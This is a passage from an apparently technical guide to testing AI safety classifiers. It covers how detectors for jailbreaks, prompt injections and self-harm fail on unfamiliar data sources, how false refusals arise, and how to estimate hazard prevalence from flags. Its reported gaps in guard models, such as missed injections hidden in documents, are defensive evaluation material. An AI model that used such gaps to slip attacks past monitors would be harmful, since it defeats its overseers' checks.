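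A urine test for pancreatic cancer is a closer comparison, because its result is positive or negative. In *Development and Analytical Evaluation of Urine-Based Test for Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*, Dekarz, Gawrońska and colleagues (2026), who work for the test's manufacturer, added high concentrations of six microbes to urine from patients and healthy people. Depending on the microbe, contamination turned 75% to 100% of the usable healthy samples positive and up to 40% of the usable cancer samples negative. These percentages come from only nine samples per microbe, and the 40% is two out of five cancer samples.

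Dekarz and colleagues started with 12 samples per microbe but excluded those that the test misclassified before they added anything. This makes new errors easier to count, but it hides any errors that the added substance corrects. In the Latin-name example, the same rule would exclude the ten pairs flagged with the common name. That would leave 28 flags in 390 pairs, an apparent rise of 7.2 points instead of 6.

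To look for masking in the council transcript, a tester would take threats that the classifier flags on their own, place each one in a harmless transcript and count the flags that disappear. The threats should include some that score just above the threshold, because a very explicit threat may stay flagged even if the transcript lowers its score considerably. If the classifier's verdicts vary at random, some flags will disappear even without the transcript, so the tester also needs to run each threat alone a second time.

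The food company should run this test too, even though its problem is false alarms. If Latin names also raise the scores of real hazards, training the classifier to ignore the names could make it miss some hazards it currently catches. Running the classifier on the same hazards before and after retraining would show how many it no longer catches.

### HateCheck and contrast sets

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of controlled tests for hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The set has 3,728 short texts in 29 tests, of which 18 cover hateful content and 11 cover harmless content that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

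The tests revealed errors that an overall accuracy figure would not show. Google's Perspective caught at least 95% of the hateful texts in 11 of the 18 tests of hateful content, but it also flagged 96% of harmless statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial service, flagged only 4% of those statements, but it caught only 9% of the hateful texts overall.

HateCheck also contains sentences that are identical except for the group they mention. One classifier trained on tweets correctly classified about 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. The rest of the wording was the same, so it can't explain the difference.

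Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed making small edits to existing test examples that usually change the correct answer. For example, they turned a negative film review into a positive one by changing a few phrases. They applied the method to ten data sets, and performance fell by up to 25%. They also measured consistency, which gives a model credit only if it answers every version of an example correctly. If an example has four versions, a model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

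Unlike the Latin-name pairs, these edits change the correct answer. A developer needs both kinds of test, for the same reason that XSTest includes unsafe prompts.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits without checking how a model responds, because otherwise the set may reflect that model's weaknesses. Failures on a contrast set reveal a problem, but a model that passes may still fail on other edits.

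*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck to ten other languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the multilingual tests to a general-purpose chatbot.

### What zero alarms can show

A test that produces no false alarms doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

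p = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if 300 trials produce no alarms, the true alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 trials without an alarm, or about 9,500 if there is one alarm. Likewise, if the verdict changes in none of 300 pairs, it could still change in up to about 1% of similar pairs.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the inputs the claim is about. Six thousand sentences made from 60 templates provide much less evidence than 6,000 separately written ones, because a classifier that classifies one sentence from a template correctly will probably do the same for most of the others. Of the 3,901 texts initially written for HateCheck, 3,495 came from 460 templates.

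Knowing how a classifier works can sometimes justify a stronger conclusion than the test results alone. WildGuard never receives the images, so the rate at which it flags them must be zero. Without knowing this, finding no flags on 300 images would be consistent with a rate of up to 1%.

### Poorly matched pairs and disputed labels

An edit can change more than the developer intended. CLSI warns that a laboratory may wrongly identify a substance as an interferent if it tests a form of the substance that doesn't occur naturally. Similarly, a classifier may react differently to a correctly spelled full Latin name than to what customers may write, such as "*P. roqueforti*" or a misspelling. To reduce this problem, the developer could start from real questions, replacing Latin names with common ones in half the pairs and common names with Latin ones in the other half.

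Some edits also change the meaning. Replacing "bacteria in tinned food" with "*Clostridium botulinum*" turns a general question into one about a particular dangerous organism. Suppose reviewers reject eight of the 400 pairs for this reason, and all eight are among the 28 flagged only with the Latin name. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.5. The effect is still distinguishable from zero, but the interval's lower end is now below the developer's 2-point limit. The reviewers must check all 400 pairs without seeing the verdicts, because if they examined only the 28, they could remove only evidence of interference.

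Experts may also disagree about whether an input belongs to the target. For HateCheck, five people labelled each text, and Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also removed other texts from the same templates, bringing the total to 173, and left out humour because there was no consensus about when a joke is hateful. The remaining labels are reliable, but the results provide little evidence about how classifiers handle disputed cases.

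A paired test can still use some cases where experts disagree about the correct label. For example, two experts may disagree about whether a joke is hateful but agree that correcting its spelling doesn't change the answer. If the classifier flags only one version, at least one of its labels is wrong, even though the experts can't agree on which.

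## Testing on data from sources the classifier has not seen

Matched pairs can only test features that a developer already suspects. A classifier may also rely on features that nobody has thought of, such as the layout of the emails in its training data. The developer can check for this by testing the classifier on inputs from a source that was not used in its training. A sharp rise in errors shows that the earlier results depended on inputs that resembled the training data, though it doesn't identify the feature responsible.

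### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Developers commonly shuffle all their labelled samples, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. Both parts then contain samples from the same sources, with the same formatting, topics and labelling habits. Suppose a developer builds a prompt injection detector from 1,000 harmless office emails, which all begin with "Subject:", and 1,000 attacks that people typed into a chatbot. The rule "flag anything that doesn't begin with 'Subject:'" is right about every training and test sample, however the developer shuffles them. In use, a detector that learned this rule would flag every harmless chat message and miss every attack hidden in an email.

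Ordinary cross-validation has the same weakness. The developer shuffles the samples, divides them into parts, usually five, trains on all but one and tests on that one, then repeats until each part has been the test set. Averaging the results reduces the effect of chance, but every part still contains samples from every source.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the samples by source instead:

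1. Group the samples by source, treating sources with a common origin as one group.
2. Delete any duplicates that appear in more than one group.
3. Set one group aside, train a classifier on all the others, and choose its threshold without looking at the group set aside.
4. Test the classifier on that group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every group, and report each result separately.

For data sets D₁ to D_K, each result is

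resultᵢ = metric(classifier trained on every data set except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

The developer uses the K classifiers, each trained with one source left out, only for this test, and can still train the final version on all the data. Testing on the left-out source gives a false-alarm rate if its samples are harmless and a miss rate if they are hazards. A developer whose harmless samples are all office emails and whose hazards are all chat attacks couldn't run this test, because leaving out either source would leave only one kind of sample to train on.

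### Eighteen data sets of prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to classifiers for malicious prompts. The target covered harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Fomin collected 18 data sets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that used the same set-up. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier can label samples from those 11 correctly just by recognising their source.

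Most of the classifiers were simple probes. Fomin measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The share of pairs it ranked wrongly therefore rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000.

The result was similar for Google's Gemma 3 27B, where the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and worse for two small Qwen models from Alibaba, where it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. Fomin chose which layer of these models to read by comparing the layers' leave-one-dataset-out results, so the true falls may be slightly larger.

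Six of the data sets have an official test portion, which allows a direct comparison for the Llama probe:

| Data set | Content | Errors with the rest of the data set in training | Errors with the data set left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% malicious | 5.5% | 30.9% |
| Qualifire | 40% malicious | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Enron | Harmless company emails | 0.8% | 17.4% |
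| SafeGuard | 30% malicious | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Deepset | 37% malicious | 19.8% | 22.3% |

The two error rates come from different samples of each data set. Deepset's official test set has only 116 samples, so the small difference between its two error rates could easily be due to chance.

All the errors on Enron are false alarms. The rate probably increased twentyfold because most of the other emails in the collection came from sets of attacks, so a probe trained without Enron learned to associate email itself with attacks. A developer who expects email could prevent this by adding ordinary emails to the training data. The 17.4% figure is more useful as a warning that the same problem could occur with any harmless format the developer forgets to include.

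Data sets with a single kind of label explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five of the mixed data sets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe's training data did not include the source.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate source. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, the probes caught about 71% of the requests, but they caught only 45% with both left out. A test that keeps a similar data set in training can therefore overstate how well a classifier handles new material.

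The fall in AUC may overstate the problem, because the overall AUC compares scores from different classifiers, one for each data set, as if they were on the same scale. The scales do seem to differ, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some data sets to 0.73 for another. But different scales can't explain poor rankings within a single data set, and the AUC was only 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of attacks embedded in emails, code and tables.

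### Searching for the shortcuts

Fomin then looked for features that identified a data set instead of an attack. For this he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin retrained the probe with each data set left out in turn and calculated

retention = the lowest weight the feature had in any of these probes ÷ its weight in the full probe

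If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and 0.5 after one data set is removed, its retention is 0.25. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe (28%) were shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Another classifier identified which of the 18 data sets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. However, removing the 14 shortcut features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features carried much the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the fall in performance.

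Seven attempted fixes also achieved little, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. They included giving more weight to small data sets and training the classifier so that it could not tell the data sets apart. The worst fix removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the data sets, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a data set apparently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can make the classifier less accurate.

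*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a smaller drop in performance for a detector that tracks how signs of harm develop across a model's layers. When the detector was trained on one data set and tested on another, its F1 score fell by 4 to 8 points, less than the scores of the two methods it was compared with. An ordinary test, on data from the same source as the training data, would not reveal even this smaller drop.

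### Comparing the probe with existing detectors

Fomin compared the Llama probe, always tested on data sets it had not seen, with three alternatives: Meta's PromptGuard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to act as a judge. Each cell gives the alternative's detection rate first, then the probe's at the same false-alarm rate:

| Alternative | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections hidden in documents |
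|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37% / 46% | 49% / 20% | 37% / 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% / 64% | 29% / 56% | 27% / 60% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 86% / 67% | 60% / 63% | 7% / 65% |

In the paper's table, the probe does not beat PromptGuard 2 on hidden injections at the strictest setting, which is closest to what a busy service would need. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that the probe beats all three existing detectors on these injections at matched false-alarm rates. The comparison may be unfair to the probe, since the existing detectors could have trained on some of these public data sets.

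Two specialised prompt injection detectors did badly in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught none of the harmful requests, which is a coverage gap because a harmful request need not contain an injection. Deepset's caught nearly everything but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The judge caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections across four versions of its instructions, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

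### A self-harm detector in use

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe the same problem in a detector that IBM developed for self-harm content. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. On other posts from those forums, it caught 96% of the self-harm posts and flagged 1.8% of the rest.

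They then tested the detector on 20,000 entries from IBM's chatbot logs, keeping only entries on which five annotators agreed. The published rates imply that 89 entries concerned self-harm. The detector found 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms, so 70% of its flags were wrong. Zhang and Ren say that false refusals make detectors like this almost unusable.

But the false-alarm rate on the logs was 0.37%, about a fifth of the rate on Reddit. Precision was low because self-harm was rare in the logs. If the detector's error rates had matched those on Reddit, it would have raised about 350 false alarms on the logs and found about 85 cases, for a precision of 20% instead of 30%. Its sensitivity did get worse, dropping from 96% on Reddit to 36% on the logs.

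Zhang and Ren hypothesized two causes: text from language models differs from human writing, and people discuss many more subjects with a chatbot than on two forums. The test on company data appears to be the first of their five experiments, which they do not number.

Two more experiments addressed the first hypothesis. Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, and the detector's sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%. An automatic comparison rated over 98% of the paraphrases as close in meaning to the originals, but it can miss lost content. One example scored 0.91 out of 1 although the paraphrase had dropped the writer's statement about feeling alone, so lost content may explain some of the posts the detector missed. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%, so machine-written style does little to explain false refusals.

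For the second hypothesis, they collected the detector's false alarms from the logs and used them as harmless training examples. One new detector learned three classes: self-harm posts, teenagers' posts and the false alarms. The other learned only two, because Zhang and Ren left out the teenagers' posts. The counts below follow from the published rates on the 20,000 log entries:

| Detector | Self-harm entries found (of 89) | False alarms | Precision |
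|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Three classes | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Two classes | 85 | 28 | 75% |

Both new detectors did far better than the original, and the choice between them is close. The three-class detector raised ten fewer false alarms than the other but missed two more cases. The improvement supports the second hypothesis, but the added examples came from the same logs as the test, so the test no longer used a source that was unfamiliar to the new detectors. They might do much worse on another company's chatbot.

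It is also unclear why adding only harmless examples raised sensitivity from 36% to over 90%, and Zhang and Ren offer no explanation. Such examples would normally make a detector less likely to flag anything.

### Professional fields and policies

A new source can also differ in its subject or in the rules that apply to it. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also called GuardSet-X, uses more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields. Language models wrote requests and conversations that broke each rule, then edited them as little as possible to make harmless counterparts. The benchmark has over 100,000 samples, about half of them unsafe.

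The table gives F1 scores for seven of the 19 classifiers they tested:

| Classifier | Online communities | Finance | Law | Code | Cyber-security | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71 | 90 | 80 | 64 | 85 | 68 | 78 |
| WildGuard | 74 | 87 | 76 | 55 | 80 | 57 | 66 |
| MDJudge 2 | 75 | 77 | 66 | 57 | 89 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 61 | 65 | 62 | 51 | 88 | 48 | 64 |
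| Llama Guard 4 | 66 | 59 | 57 | 39 | 84 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 47 | 47 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 21 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 59 | 10 | 17 |

A classifier that flags everything in a balanced test gets an F1 of 67, from 50% precision and 100% recall. Only one of the 19 classifiers, the smaller Granite Guardian, scored higher than that on rules from the EU AI Act. Many of these failures are probably coverage gaps, since developers wrote their policies for violence or hate speech and not for the practices the Act prohibits. Results were quite different on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where MDJudge 2 scored 18 points higher than on the AI Act. Even a good result on one regulation is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on another.

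Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions of Llama Guard cover more risks. They base this on Instagram's policies, where the average F1 rose from 29 for the first version to 61 for the fourth. Meta owns Instagram and also makes Llama Guard. Outside social media, the fourth version did worse than the second in every field.

They also find that a smaller model can beat a larger one, citing Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version averaged 49 against 42 for the 8-billion version. But the smaller model's scores imply a precision of about 50% in every field, the same as random guessing. It scored higher because guessing flags half of the hazards, while the larger model flagged very few in some fields.

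*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical language makes guard models vulnerable in specialist fields. *Poly-Guard*'s results in finance and law suggest that this varies by model. Granite Guardian did better in both fields than on social media, whereas Llama Guard 4 did worse. However, language models wrote all of *Poly-Guard*'s samples, so the results can't show how these classifiers would handle what bankers and lawyers type.

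### Sampling what the classifier did not flag

Live traffic avoids that problem, but it arrives without labels, so someone has to decide which items to check. Reviewing only flagged items doesn't show how many cases the detector missed, though they are the obvious ones to check because there are few of them and each might need action. In the IBM logs, reviewers of the original detector's flags would have seen 32 real cases and 74 false alarms. They would have learned that precision was 30% but nothing about the 57 cases the detector missed.

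Reviewers therefore need to sample unflagged items too. The IBM logs had 19,894 unflagged items, and 57 of them (about 0.29%) concerned self-harm. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 at random and found three cases, about the expected number. The 95% interval for the number of misses in the whole log would be about 12 to 174. Since the detector found 32 cases, its sensitivity could be between 16% and 72%. If reviewers read only 300 items, they would have a 42% chance of finding no misses and might wrongly conclude that there were none.

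Reviewing unflagged requests to find missed hazards quickly becomes impractical as hazards get rarer. In the invented example of a million requests with 100 hazards, a classifier with 95% sensitivity leaves five hazards among about 997,000 unflagged requests. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 of these requests, on average, to find one missed hazard, which would take roughly ten months of full-time work at 30 seconds per request.

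Reviewers can find more misses per hour by focusing on items that scored just below the threshold or that a different classifier flagged. They still need some randomly chosen items, because both classifiers may give a hazard in an unfamiliar form a score near zero.

The same bias can enter a test set. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took their harmless examples from WildChat, which they knew contained some jailbreaks. To find them, they generated a reply to each prompt, ran OpenAI's moderation service on the replies, and read the 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged, finding 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak whose reply was not flagged stayed in the data set as "harmless", so a detector's correct flag on it would count as a false positive.

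### Changes in traffic over time

Even a large, well-chosen sample represents only the period it came from. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from early 2023, then tested it on data from the following nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks became popular.

When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with about 4% for the original detector, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1% for both. Retraining worked equally well whether people labelled the new data or the detector's own classifications were used as labels. The detector could label its own training data because each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to the previous week's for it to recognise most of them and learn from the small differences.

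That probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be now. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks from only 76 templates on one website, so the same wording appeared many times in the data with different requests attached. They also assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector. If a completely new kind of attack appeared, the detector would label it harmless and then train on that label.

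To catch such attacks, they built a second system that starts from harmful replies instead of suspicious prompts. They decided against using the detector's flags to choose which prompts to examine, because that would exclude whatever the detector missed. The second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, worse than the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of jailbreak that the detector did not recognise.

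Harmless traffic changes as well. If biology homework in the invented example rose from 1% to 3% of requests before exams, false alarms would rise from about 2,500 to 6,500 and precision would fall from 3.7% to 1.4%, even if the classifier and the hazards stayed the same. A developer can distinguish changes in the classifier from changes in the traffic by rerunning a fixed test set and also labelling a fresh random sample each month. If results on the fixed set change, the classifier has changed. If only the results on the fresh samples change, the traffic has probably changed.

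The fixed set matters most after retraining, because a classifier that learns new hazards may get worse at old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that updates itself on unfamiliar attacks, and checks for such losses by testing it on the same 954 ordinary prompts before and after updating. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) uses both kinds of test on a guard model in commercial use. The model's developers build test sets for six new threats, mainly from live traffic, and rerun six public benchmarks, including XSTest, after each update to check whether the model has lost general ability.

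## Estimating the true rate of hazards from a classifier's flags

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know what share of its requests are hazardous, for instance to see whether misuse is rising. The easiest figure to report is the share its classifier flags, but this includes false alarms and leaves out missed hazards, and the two errors rarely cancel out. If the company knows how often the classifier makes each error, it can correct for both, but the correction is unreliable when hazards are rare or the traffic changes.

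### Why the flag rate is biased

Some flags come from hazards that the classifier catches, and the rest from harmless inputs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 1% of requests even when none are hazardous. If 10% are hazardous, it flags only 8.9%. The flag rate equals the prevalence only when about 4.8% of requests are hazardous. Most hazards are much rarer than that, so the flag rate usually overstates their prevalence.

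*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects Pinterest, which uses a language model to label a sample of posts every day. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to posts violating a policy, so popular posts count for more. Suppose the true share is 0.1%, and the language model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The measured share would be 0.19%, almost double the true share. Dobi and colleagues say the false alarms are mostly borderline posts, so an inflated figure still reflects a worse experience for users. They still count these false alarms as errors because the figure is supposed to follow the written policy.

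### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, and the division scales up what is left to account for missed hazards. If the classifier above flags 2% of requests, the estimate is

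(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27%

If specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the estimate would be 0.64%, and at 98% it would be zero. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only to 1.45%.

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity is hard to measure. In a test on 1,000 harmless requests, the company would expect 10 false alarms at 99% specificity and 15 at 98.5%. A classifier with a true specificity of 98.5% would raise 10 or fewer about one time in eight. The company would then estimate its specificity at 99% or higher, and could easily report twice the true prevalence.

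The correction can be large for real classifiers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic. Judged by the data set's reference labels, it caught 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of toxic comments to about 7.6%. The reference labels cover all the comments, so they already give this share directly. A company normally has trusted labels for only a small calibration set and has to estimate both error rates from it.

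### How many labels, and of which kind

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to LLM judges. Researchers often report a chatbot's accuracy as the share of its answers that a judge accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, that share overstates the true accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

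Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in all three inputs. Let F be the flag rate among n inputs, π the estimated prevalence, Se the sensitivity measured on m₁ labelled hazards, and Sp the specificity measured on m₀ labelled harmless inputs. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

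For small calibration sets, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each kind of label. If the estimate of 1.27% came from a million requests, 1,000 labelled harmless inputs and 100 labelled hazards, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.0%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so classifying another million requests would barely narrow the interval.

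It therefore pays to label more harmless inputs than hazards. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with, for example, ten labels of each kind, followed by an allocation of roughly

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)]

which is about 11 to 1 here. Splitting the 1,100 labels equally would make the interval over a third wider. The rule uses the flag rate as a stand-in for prevalence, and the best ratio in this example is actually about 19 to 1, but the difference hardly affects the interval.

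In simulations, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values where the two errors canceled out.

However, the labels might give a more precise estimate without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their method with counting the correct answers in a human-labelled random sample. With many labels, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

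The example classifier doesn't pass this test either, because hazards are so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate is large by comparison. Counting hazards also takes less work than it seems. People would have to read about 7,900 random requests to find 100 hazards for the calibration set, and a simple count of the hazards in those requests would already give the prevalence to within about 0.25 percentage points.

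### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines the count with the classifier's flags. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the company uses it to measure how far the flag rate exceeds the hazard rate:

estimate = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − hazard rate in the sample)

Suppose people review 1,100 random requests and find 14 hazards, while the classifier flags 25 of the same requests. The flag rate in the sample exceeds the hazard rate by 11 in 1,100, or 1 percentage point. If the classifier flags 2% of all traffic, the PPI estimate of the hazard rate is 2% minus 1 percentage point, or 1%.

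Counting alone would have given 1.27%. PPI gives a lower figure because 2.27% of the sample was flagged, more than the 2% in all traffic, which suggests that the sample also happened to contain too many hazards. But only about half of this classifier's flags are correct, so an adjustment by the full difference is too large. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight λ:

estimate = hazard rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

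Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the simple count. In this example the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.14%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that, with a large random calibration set, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. The table applies their formulas to the example classifier, with 1,100 random labels and a flag rate known exactly:

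| Method | 95% margin of error around 1.27% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.81 points |
| Counting the labelled hazards | ±0.66 points |
| PPI | ±0.66 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.51 points |

These margins are rough because such a sample contains only about 14 hazards. They still show that the choice of method matters, and that ordinary PPI barely improves on counting when half the flags are wrong.

Chen and colleagues simulated prevalences from 10% to 90%, but most hazards are much rarer. With judges that were right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when only 20 of the 2,000 inputs had labels.

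They then estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes for 10% of the comparisons and an LLM judge for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which hardly rules anything out. The calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes, and counting that many votes alone gives an interval no wider than about 0.26. The LLM judges therefore seem to have added nothing, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found on the same platform.

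PPI requires the labelled sample to have the same prevalence as the traffic, which is a drawback when hazards are rare. Suppose half the inputs in the company's calibration set are hazards. The example classifier would flag 40.5% of that set, 9.5 points below its hazard rate. PPI would add those 9.5 points to the traffic's flag rate and report a prevalence of 11.5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 1.27%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of hazards in the set. Lee and colleagues show the same difference in a simulation and give it as a reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues leave such changes in prevalence to future work.

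### Reusing error rates for another model

A calibration set is expensive, so it is tempting to measure an LLM judge's error rates once and use them for every chatbot it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology and maths questions whose answers were already known. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers favour Gemma 3, and the brackets give 95% intervals:

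| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Maths (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made the error much worse and made the wrong model look like the clear winner. The judge was much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen 2.5's, with a Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so when J is 0.1, an error of 2 points in the numerator becomes 20 points in the result. PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size. Its weight λ shrinks towards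 zero when J is low, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to apply the same error rates to both models, but doing so can mislead even when the difference is small. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear gap between two almost equally accurate models.

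The same problem can arise when researchers compare how often two chatbots give harmful answers. If one chatbot apologises more, and apologies make the judge less likely to flag an answer, the judge's sensitivity will differ between the two. Each chatbot then needs its own calibration set, which removes much of the expected saving.

### When the harmless traffic changes

Lee and colleagues say that their estimator remains unbiased when the calibration data and the traffic differ. This is true if prevalence is the only difference. If the harmless inputs also differ, the specificity can change even though the classifier hasn't. An interferent can cause this change.

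Take the invented biology classifier again, with its false-alarm rates of 20% on homework and 0.05% on other harmless requests and its sensitivity of 95%. The company measures its specificity in a month when homework is 1% of traffic and gets about 99.75%. It then uses that value every month:

| Homework's share of traffic | Actual specificity | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence | True prevalence |
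|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.75% | 0.26% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3%, before exams | 99.35% | 0.66% | 0.43% | 0.01% |
| 0.5%, in the holidays | 99.85% | 0.16% | −0.10% | 0.01% |

Before exams, the estimate is about 43 times too high. A reader of the monthly figures would think that misuse had risen sharply, when only the amount of homework had changed. The holiday estimate is obviously wrong because prevalence can't be negative, but the exam estimate looks plausible. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the error, since it is also calculated from the old specificity.

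The company needs labels from the month it wants to measure, not more labels from the first month. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, so it can update its error-rate estimates as the traffic changes. When the measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest has the language model relabel the same posts, and experts check the posts that contributed most to the jump before anyone accepts it as real.

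### Correcting by group

If the company knows which group of requests causes the trouble, it can correct each group separately. Lee and colleagues suggest this for judges that treat short and long answers differently. The steps are:

1. Sort all requests into groups by something the company can observe, such as their topic.
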